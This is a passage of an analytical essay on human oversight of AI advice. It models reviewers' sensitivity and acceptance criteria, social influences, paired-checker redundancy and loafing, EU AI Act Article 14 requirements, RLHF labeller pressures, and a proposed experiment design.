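*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *w* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × (1 − *v*)

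The first term covers cases where the reviewer and the AI are both right, and the model assumes that she then keeps her answer. The second covers cases where she is right and resists wrong advice, and the third covers cases where she is wrong and accepts correct advice.

Suppose again that the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Across the paper's 10 datasets, people who disagreed with the AI rejected 80% of its wrong advice and 66% of its right advice. At those rates, about 75% of final decisions would be correct, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

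The model correctly predicted whether giving people advice or using an independent tiebreaker would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This test is less demanding than it sounds because the researchers estimated the two rates from the same data.

The two rates don't explain why a reviewer's behaviour changes. If a doctor stops more unsafe doses after a colleague joins her, she may have become better at spotting them, or she may be stopping more doses of every kind.

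### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. In this theory, each recommendation looks wrong to the doctor to some degree. Wrong recommendations look worse on average, but some right ones look bad and some wrong ones look fine. She rejects any that look worse than a certain cut-off.

Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. With a negative criterion she rejects advice readily, and with a positive one she rejects it only if it looks quite bad.

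Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this theory to study how well people detect an AI's errors. Two rejection rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

*d′* = z(wrong advice rejected) − z(right advice rejected)

*c* = −½ × [z(wrong advice rejected) + z(right advice rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. *Beyond AI advice* uses the same formulas but counts acceptances instead of rejections, which reverses the sign of *c*.

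The physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Those percentages convert to z-scores of 0.95 and −0.55, which give a sensitivity of about 1.51 and a criterion of about −0.20. The negative criterion means the physicians were slightly inclined to reject recommendations.

Now suppose a colleague's encouragement moves the criterion 0.3 towards acceptance but doesn't change sensitivity. The physicians would stop about 74% of unsafe recommendations and 20% of safe ones. They would let more dangerous doses through, even though they could tell safe and unsafe recommendations apart just as well.

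That push could still be worthwhile. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, it would prevent about 89 needless stops and let through about four more unsafe doses. It would do more harm than good only if accepting an unsafe dose were more than about 20 times as harmful as stopping a safe one, which might well be true for a drug that can kill.

The table compares this push with two other effects a colleague might have.

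| | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the simulation | 83% | 29% |
| Colleague encourages acceptance (criterion up 0.3) | 74% | 20% |
| Colleague spreads suspicion (criterion down 0.25) | 89% | 38% |
| Colleague supplies useful evidence (sensitivity up to 2) | 89% | 21% |

An experiment that tested only unsafe advice could not distinguish the last two rows, even though one colleague has made the physicians more suspicious of all advice and the other has made them better at telling safe advice from unsafe advice.

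These numbers are only illustrative, because they pool all 38 physicians. Each physician saw just two unsafe recommendations, too few to calculate individual sensitivity. Pooling can make physicians look less sensitive than they are. Suppose two physicians both have a sensitivity of 2, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1. The first rejects 98% of wrong advice and 50% of right advice, and the second rejects 50% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice. Sensitivity calculated from their average rates, 74% and 26%, would be only 1.28.

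The criterion also depends on what people are asked. A physician might disagree with a dose without considering it a threat to the patient, so Festor and colleagues asked physicians whether they would stop the AI. Counting every disagreement as a rejection would probably have made the physicians seem more willing to reject the AI's recommendations.

### Moving the criterion by itself

Presenting the same advice differently can shift the criterion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations were correct and others broke one requirement. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant appeared to have checked its own work and whether each piece of evidence was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

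The checkers together caught more than 99% of the errors whether or not they saw such an account. But as the account became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible checker rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the evidence reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them, and the two most advanced models were hardly affected. Accuracy alone would not have shown whether the checkers had become worse at spotting errors or just more likely to reject any recommendation.

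No people took part, so the result doesn't show how a human reviewer would react. Because the checkers also caught nearly everything throughout, the experiment could have missed a considerable loss of sensitivity.

Designers can set the criterion of an automated system too. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens & Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots with a collision alert. In one experiment, the alert sounded for 78% of real conflicts and 29% of harmless aircraft. In another, with a lower threshold, it sounded for 91% of real conflicts and 47% of harmless aircraft. The alert's sensitivity was about 1.3 or 1.4 in both experiments, so the lower-threshold alert caught more conflicts mainly by sounding more often. Pilots complied less readily with the alert that gave more false alarms. The comparison varied the automation and involved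 no third party.

Wickens and Colcombe distinguish compliance, which is how people respond when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how they behave while it is silent. A model of acceptance covers only compliance. If a colleague's praise for the AI made a doctor less watchful between alerts, the model would not capture that effect.

### The acceptance equation

Other people can enter the model as additions to the criterion:

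chance of accepting = Φ(evidence + *c*₀ + endorsement + visibility + rank)

Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability. The evidence term is +*d′*/2 when the advice is right and −*d′*/2 when it is wrong. *c*₀ is the reviewer's criterion when nobody else is involved. Each of the last three terms is positive if it makes acceptance more likely and negative if it makes rejection more likely.

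With no social terms, the physicians' parameters give acceptance rates of Φ(0.75 − 0.20), or 71%, for safe advice and Φ(−0.75 − 0.20), or 17%, for unsafe advice. These match the rates in the simulation because the two parameters were derived from those rates.

The experiments described earlier provide rough values for some of the terms.

| Influence | Estimated push | What the study varied |
|---|---|---|
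| Nurse argues for unsafe advice | +0.2 | AI advice, with no silent nurse for comparison |
| Peer agrees with the AI on a film review | −0.2 | Second opinion |
| Peer disagrees with the AI on a film review | −0.7 | Second opinion |
| Evaluator can see AI use | −0.2 | What the observer knew |
| Superior's rank | No value | Not tested with AI recommendations |

Assuming physicians would otherwise have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, two reversals among 38 physicians would lower that to about 78%, which corresponds to a push of 0.19 from the nurse. Given the exact confidence interval around two in 38, the push could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.6. The nurse challenged physicians only about unsafe advice, so we also can't tell whether the argument moved their criterion or reduced their sensitivity.

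The film review experiment included both right and wrong advice, so its results can separate sensitivity from the criterion. Converting the acceptance rates for Lu and colleagues' participants gives a sensitivity of 0.32 without a second opinion, 0.40 when the peer agreed with the AI and 0.31 when the peer disagreed. Those differences are small, but the criterion fell from 0.97 without a second opinion to 0.75 with agreement and 0.28 with disagreement. Peers therefore seem to have made participants less willing to accept advice without making them much better at judging it.

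The nurse's argument and the peer's agreement have opposite signs here, so a single endorsement value for both situations would be misleading.

Visibility has the most consistent estimate. When Almog let an evaluator see how often workers switched to the AI's answer, switching after a disagreement fell from 64% to 56%, a push of −0.21. In the video call experiment, the corresponding rate fell from 78.7% to 71.8%, a push of −0.22. But visibility can also increase acceptance, as when judges facing reelection became more likely to follow advice to detain defendants. The sign of the term should therefore depend on what the observer wants to see.

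In Almog's mathematical model, observation lowers accuracy whether the observer penalises AI use or rewards it. This follows from the assumption that an unobserved worker already uses the best cut-off, so any push moves her away from it. But many people start with a worse cut-off. In the datasets from *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with the AI had a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about −0.63, although the AI was right in most of those disagreements. A push of 0.3 towards acceptance would have raised their overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

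The model has no measured value for rank, because the experiments with trainees involved no AI and nobody in the regret study had to accept a recommendation. A senior person who says nothing may not push the decision either way, so rank probably works by strengthening the effect of an endorsement, an objection or an observer. If so, the equation should multiply those effects by rank instead of adding rank as a separate term.

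Nobody has tested whether the other terms simply add up. If they do, influences can cancel out. A nurse who argues for the AI (+0.2) but also notices how often the doctor depends on it (−0.2) might leave acceptance unchanged, and an experiment that only added a nurse would find no effect. Many real roles combine influences. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a radiology example in which a senior radiologist audits decisions made by frontline doctors. The auditor is both an observer and a superior to those doctors.

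Other people can also change the evidence term. Hart's observation about the dialysis catheter gave the physician a reason to doubt that particular treatment, rather than making the physician less willing to accept the AI's recommendations in general. Accountability may also raise sensitivity if it makes people check their instruments.

### When two people check

The equation describes one person's decision. When two people check the same AI, the chance that an error gets past both depends on how often each catches errors and on whether they tend to miss the same ones.

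Suppose two people each catch an error with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same errors.

To find the chance that both miss, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both people miss, so the average product is the probability we want. An average product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Each average is 1 − *p*. The covariance is *r* times the two standard deviations, each of which is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore

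chance that both miss = (1 − *p*)² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The table shows the effect of loafing, which lowers *p*, and of shared blind spots, which raise *r*.

| Each person catches | Correlation | The pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.3 | 91% |
| 60% | 0 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 77% |

The pair in the last row catches less than the 80% that one diligent person would catch alone. When loafing is this severe, any correlation above about 0.17 cancels the benefit of the second checker.

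Safety engineers face a similar problem when they estimate how one human error affects the chance of the next. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe a standard method that sorts such cases into five levels, from zero to complete dependence, with an equation for each. The ends of that scale correspond to correlations of 0 and 1 in this model. They are using experimental data to update the equations, but no comparable measurements exist for two people checking an AI's advice.

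The formula counts only missed errors. If either person can stop a recommendation, a second checker also adds a chance to reject good advice. Two independent physicians with the rates from the simulation would stop 97% of unsafe doses but also half of the safe ones. Sensitivity would rise from 1.51 for one physician to 1.91 for the pair, while the criterion would move from −0.20 to −0.94. Much of the apparent improvement in safety would therefore come from a greater tendency to reject recommendations, whether safe or unsafe.

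### What the Berlin pairs did

The 2016 chemical plant experiment avoids that complication because participants could verify each of the controller's decisions for certain. In Cymek and colleagues' data, people working alone fully checked 78% of decisions, while people with a partner fully checked 59%.

With these figures, the two-checker formula can predict how many decisions at least one member of a pair should have checked.

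| | Decisions checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| Independent pair without loafing (predicted) | 137 |
| Independent pair with loafing (predicted) | 119 |
| Actual pairs | 125 |

Without loafing, the prediction for the pairs was 137 checks. Loafing should have reduced that by about 18, to 119, but they finished with 125. Positive correlation between the partners can't explain the shortfall, because it would have pushed the total below 119. The partners overlapped slightly less than chance would predict, with an implied correlation of about −0.16. Reduced individual effort therefore accounts for the whole 12-check gap, and the low overlap recovered a few of the lost checks.

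A partition separated the partners and they were not allowed to talk, which would have made it hard to divide the work. Unequal effort could also explain the negative correlation. Suppose one partner in each pair checked 78% of decisions, as though alone, and the other checked half as many, 39%. If they checked independently, the pair would cover 125 decisions and average 59% each, which matches the result. There were probably only nine pairs, so chance could easily have matched diligent people with lazy ones.

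This correlation describes which decisions people checked, not which faults they would have missed. In ordinary work, colleagues talk, share training and find the same cases difficult, which should make them more likely to miss the same faults. At the Berlin level of loafing, a correlation of about 0.21 between their misses would have made the pair no better than one person.

### When more guards mean less security

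After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards and patrols at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more security forces could produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards supported two of them.

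In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. In 1989, an engine on a DC-10 airliner exploded, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic lines, which were meant to back each other up. A shared cause like this appears as a high correlation in the two-checker formula.

The harm from social shirking, or loafing, depends on how it grows with group size. Sagan assumed a 15% loss of reliability for each added person, which can be read in two ways. In one, each added person lowers everyone's error-detection rate by 15 percentage points. If one person alone catches 80% of errors, two independent people together catch 88%, three catch slightly less, four catch 82% and five catch only 67%.

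If each newcomer instead removes 15% of everyone's current rate, performance peaks at 93% with four or five people and doesn't fall below one person's until there are 13. Sagan's conclusion could therefore be a serious concern for a five-person team or irrelevant to it, depending on how much each added person lowers everyone's rate, which can't be determined from experiments with pairs.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives loafing from people's incentives instead of assuming a fixed rate of it. Each person dislikes the effort of monitoring, and everyone receives the same punishment if an error gets past the whole team. An extra member makes that punishment less likely, so each person chooses to monitor less. Whether the larger team is still more reliable depends on how quickly monitoring becomes harder as a person approaches perfection.

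If halving your share of missed errors always takes the same extra effort, someone who misses 20% of errors alone will miss 45% with a partner. Together they will miss 20%, so the second person adds nothing. But if each halving takes twice as much effort as the one before, each partner will miss 34% and the pair only 12%. Loafing then spares people the most demanding part of the work, and the team keeps much of the benefit of having a second person.

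In Cheng's model, people care only about the team's failures. Individual feedback, the remedy tested in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, should weaken this incentive by making each person accountable for their own misses. It would help less with shared blind spots, since two conscientious people can believe the same wrong explanation.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because the safeguards seem stronger. Suppose a hospital's AI is wrong in 5% of cases and one reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving uncaught errors in 1% of cases. The hospital adds a second reviewer, and despite some loafing the pair catches 84%. Reassured by the double check, managers then let the AI handle harder cases, in which it is wrong 10% of the time. Now 1.6% of cases have uncaught errors, even though two reviewers catch a larger share of the errors than one did.

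## Oversight rules and experiments built around one reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, credit and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that develop such systems must help overseers stay alert to their own tendency to trust the output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override the output or stop the system.

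This duty treats automation bias as something that happens between one person and one system, and a developer might try to meet the duty by showing a warning on the screen. A warning could help a doctor who trusts the AI too much, but it would do little for one who doubts the dose the AI recommends and accepts it because her consultant likes the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that psychologists trace automation bias partly to the social environment and to whether people are accountable for outcomes. The developer controls neither factor, while the hospital or company using the system has much more control over both. But the Act only requires the hospital or company to assign competent, trained people and give them authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement should include making those people aware of automation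 bias.

They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A single decision rarely proves bias, and re-enacting the situation as an experiment would cost too much, so courts would probably rely on experts who review the working conditions. An expert might see from the time stamps that a doctor approved doses within seconds, but not that a consultant was standing behind her.

None of these duties apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

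### Two people checking separately

Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification systems, which can, for example, match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate, and those authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

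The word "separately" means that two people must each confirm the result, but their judgments may not be independent. The Act's explanatory text, *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the same recital, automatic log entries could be enough to record the two checks. Neither text requires the second person to decide without knowing what the first decided.

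In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from parallel checks, in which each person decides without seeing the other's decision. The Act's wording seems to allow either.

The choice could matter a great deal. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong matches and each person, checking alone, would catch 80% of them. Two independent checks would let four wrong matches through. If the second person instead copied the first person's confirmations half the time, 12 would get through, each logged with two confirmations. Even parallel checks wouldn't be fully independent, because a close resemblance could fool both people.

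The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, goes further than the Act. It recommends that more than one person independently oversee high-impact decisions, and that institutions record how often these people agree and use a documented procedure to settle disagreements.

A high agreement rate could mean that both people are careful or that one copies the other. The checklist also suggests planting simulated errors to keep overseers alert, and those errors could help distinguish the two cases. If each person misses 20% of the planted errors and they check independently, only 4% should get past both. If 12% get past both, they are probably copying each other or have the same blind spots.

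### The manager behind the reviewer

Work on oversight often describes the overseer as an individual. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) refers to "a human oversight person" and concentrates on the screen that person uses, although it also calls the design of the job an overlooked part of oversight. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), compliance tests will probably range from checklists to experiments. One sample checklist item is whether "the human oversight person" knows about their tendency to overtrust AI. An auditor could mark that item as met after a training session without learning whether the person would contradict the AI in front of a manager.

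Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

Testing those advisers alone at a screen might have shown that they were good at spotting wrong classifications, and led researchers to expect many more overrides than the offices recorded. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little training, so we can't tell how much of their acceptance was due to their managers. But where a manager had prohibited overrides, better training or a clearer screen would have done little to increase them.

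Employers can also influence reviewers without giving an order. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals. Some received hiring or lending recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiments varied the AI's advice, so they can't show how the same people would have acted under a different employer.

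Some recent proposals pay more attention to the organisation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that organisational pressure can lead reviewers to merely confirm a system's output, and recommends checking whether they have the authority to disagree and are protected when they do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system not harm a reviewer's career, and that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing.

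Kentucky's bail judges had to give reasons only when they overrode the assessment. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove that imbalance, but it might not make reviewers think harder, because "agree with assessment" is as quick to write as "flight risk". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests auditing a sample of agreements, which could show whether the reasons refer to the case.

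### One doctor at a screen

Many clinical evaluations of AI are reader studies, in which doctors work through cases, usually alone at a screen. EDPS describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite another in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Such studies show how doctors respond to an AI's mistakes when working alone. On a ward, a colleague might catch some of the same mistakes or talk the doctor into others.

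In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 difficult consultations by voice. The patient was a simulator built on a language model and the doctors worked from home, so no other person took part. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it generated diagnoses but did not show them to the doctors.

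Doctors who could see the assistant's suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations, compared with 62% for doctors who couldn't. When the assistant was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%).

Doctors also made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%) when its suggestions were hidden, so the rate with visible suggestions isn't clear evidence of severe overreliance. The difference between the two rates was not significant (p = 0.09), and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from about three percentage points lower with visible suggestions to 37 points higher. Doctors and the assistant may have made the same mistakes partly because the assistant heard only the answers to questions the doctor had chosen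 to ask.

The published counts also allow a rough comparison with correct advice, if we assume that the assistant was right in all the other consultations. Doctors agreed with 64% of its correct suggestions when the suggestions were hidden and 82% when they were visible. Showing the suggestions therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when the assistant was right and 16 when it was wrong. The doctors seem to have become more willing to agree with the assistant, but not much better at judging when it was right.

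Without the hidden suggestions, the researchers could easily have blamed the AI for every shared mistake. Researchers need a similar comparison to measure another person's influence. If a nurse had sat beside the doctor in all 260 consultations, she could have affected both the 56.9% and the 40.4%, but the difference between them would still measure only the effect of showing the AI's suggestions with a nurse present. To measure the nurse's effect, the researchers would have to leave her out of some consultations or change what she did.

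### People who judge AI answers

Developers also rely on human judgment to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare two answers from an AI and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developer then trains the AI to produce answers that score highly. A common version assumes that

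chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The formula has no term for other people's influence on the labeller. Suppose two answers are equally good, but labellers choose the longer one 70% of the time because they know their supervisor prefers longer answers. The reward model will learn to score the longer answer about 0.85 higher. Collecting more labels from the same people will make that estimate more precise but won't remove the supervisor's influence from it.

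Labellers usually work alone, so colleagues are unlikely to argue with them. But some companies check labels against reference answers, which gives a labeller who wants to keep the job a reason to guess what the checker would choose. If five labellers each pick the better answer 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. That falls to 70% if all five correctly guess the choice of one checker who is right 70% of the time.

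Companies may still have reasons to check labels. Labellers may read more carefully when they expect a check, and a developer may want them to apply a shared standard instead of their own tastes. To measure how much checking changes the labels, a company could tell a randomly chosen group of labellers that nobody will compare their choices with a reference answer.

Research on overseeing very capable AI often has a similar design. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who can't easily verify either one decides which is right. Researchers measure how often this judge chooses correctly. Experiments where the judge has no stake in the outcome are a good test of whether true arguments are more convincing than false ones, but a weaker test of how debate would work inside a company, where the judge may know that colleagues want the answer that lets them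 release a product on time.

### When one reviewer is a fair model

Studying one reviewer makes sense when the real reviewer also works alone, unobserved and without knowing what others have answered. A radiologist reading scans at home at night may work in nearly these conditions, and so may many data labellers. Adding a nurse or a consultant to an experiment on such reviewers would make it less realistic.

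Simple models are also easier to prove wrong. The two-rate model in *Beyond AI advice* makes clear predictions from very few numbers. A model with separate adjustable terms for endorsement, visibility and rank could be fitted to almost any result afterwards, so those terms are worth adding only if an experiment measures each of them.

Experiments that leave other people out may overstate or understate how much AI advice people accept. Almog's observed workers accepted less AI advice than unobserved ones, while groups in the reoffending experiment accepted more than individuals did. A hospital therefore can't use a fixed adjustment to correct a reader study for ward conditions. But it can list who will speak to the doctor before she decides and who will see her decision, and rely less on the study the longer that list is.

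### An experiment with the missing people

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could measure the missing terms. It would vary whether the AI's advice is right or wrong, whether a colleague is absent, silent, endorsing the advice or objecting to it, and whether that colleague is junior or senior to the reviewer. An absent colleague has no rank, so there are 14 combinations instead of 16.

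The reviewers could be mid-career doctors prescribing for simulated patients, and an actor could play a colleague who is either a new trainee or a consultant. Each doctor would meet only one of the two, chosen at random, but the colleague's behaviour would vary from case to case. The colleague would speak after the AI's recommended dose appears but before the doctor decides. Doctors working alone would have the same pause, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of extra time to think for social influence.

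| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Silent colleague and no colleague | Being observed |
| Endorsing colleague and silent colleague | Endorsement |
| Objecting colleague and silent colleague | Objection |
| Effect of the same words from a senior and from a junior | Rank |

Each comparison would need both right and wrong advice to separate a shift in the doctors' criterion from a change in their sensitivity. The actor's remarks should contain no facts about the patient and be equally common for right and wrong advice, so that they give no evidence about whether the advice is right. A later version could let the colleague point out something real, as Hart did with the dialysis catheter.

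An experiment could test whether the colleague's endorsement influences the doctor as evidence or because the doctor wants the colleague's approval. In half of the sessions, the colleague would leave the room before the doctor enters the dose, and the doctor would know that the colleague will never learn the decision. If the endorsement has just as much effect in those sessions, the doctor is probably treating it as information.

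The wrong doses should be only moderately wrong, and too high as often as too low. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors' prescriptions varied more when the advice was higher than what doctors prescribed unaided, and less when it was lower. If all the wrong doses were too high, researchers might be unable to distinguish a colleague's influence from a general reluctance to give large doses.

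Each doctor could treat 24 patients, six with each type of colleague behaviour, and receive wrong advice for two of every six. Doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study took about 80 seconds per case, so 24 cases would take about half an hour at a screen and longer with a live colleague.

The number of doctors needed depends on the size of the effect. The estimates below are for an 80% chance of detecting a change in acceptance of wrong advice, assuming each decision is independent.

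| Effect to detect | Doctors needed |
|---|---|
| An objection lowers acceptance from 79% to 55%, as peers' disagreement did with film reviews | About 30 |
| A colleague's behaviour changes acceptance by 10 points | About 200 |
| A senior's endorsement has an effect 10 points larger than a junior's | About 800 |

Testing the effect of rank would require the most doctors because it involves comparing two effects that are each already uncertain. Nagendran and colleagues considered their 86 doctors a large sample for this kind of study, so a first experiment would do better to focus on objections. Recording how far each doctor moves towards the AI's dose, instead of only whether they accept it, could somewhat reduce the number of doctors needed.

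The colleague could also appear by video, which would let doctors from many hospitals take part. A short call was enough to change how Almog's participants used AI advice, but a colleague on video can't accompany a doctor from patient to patient.
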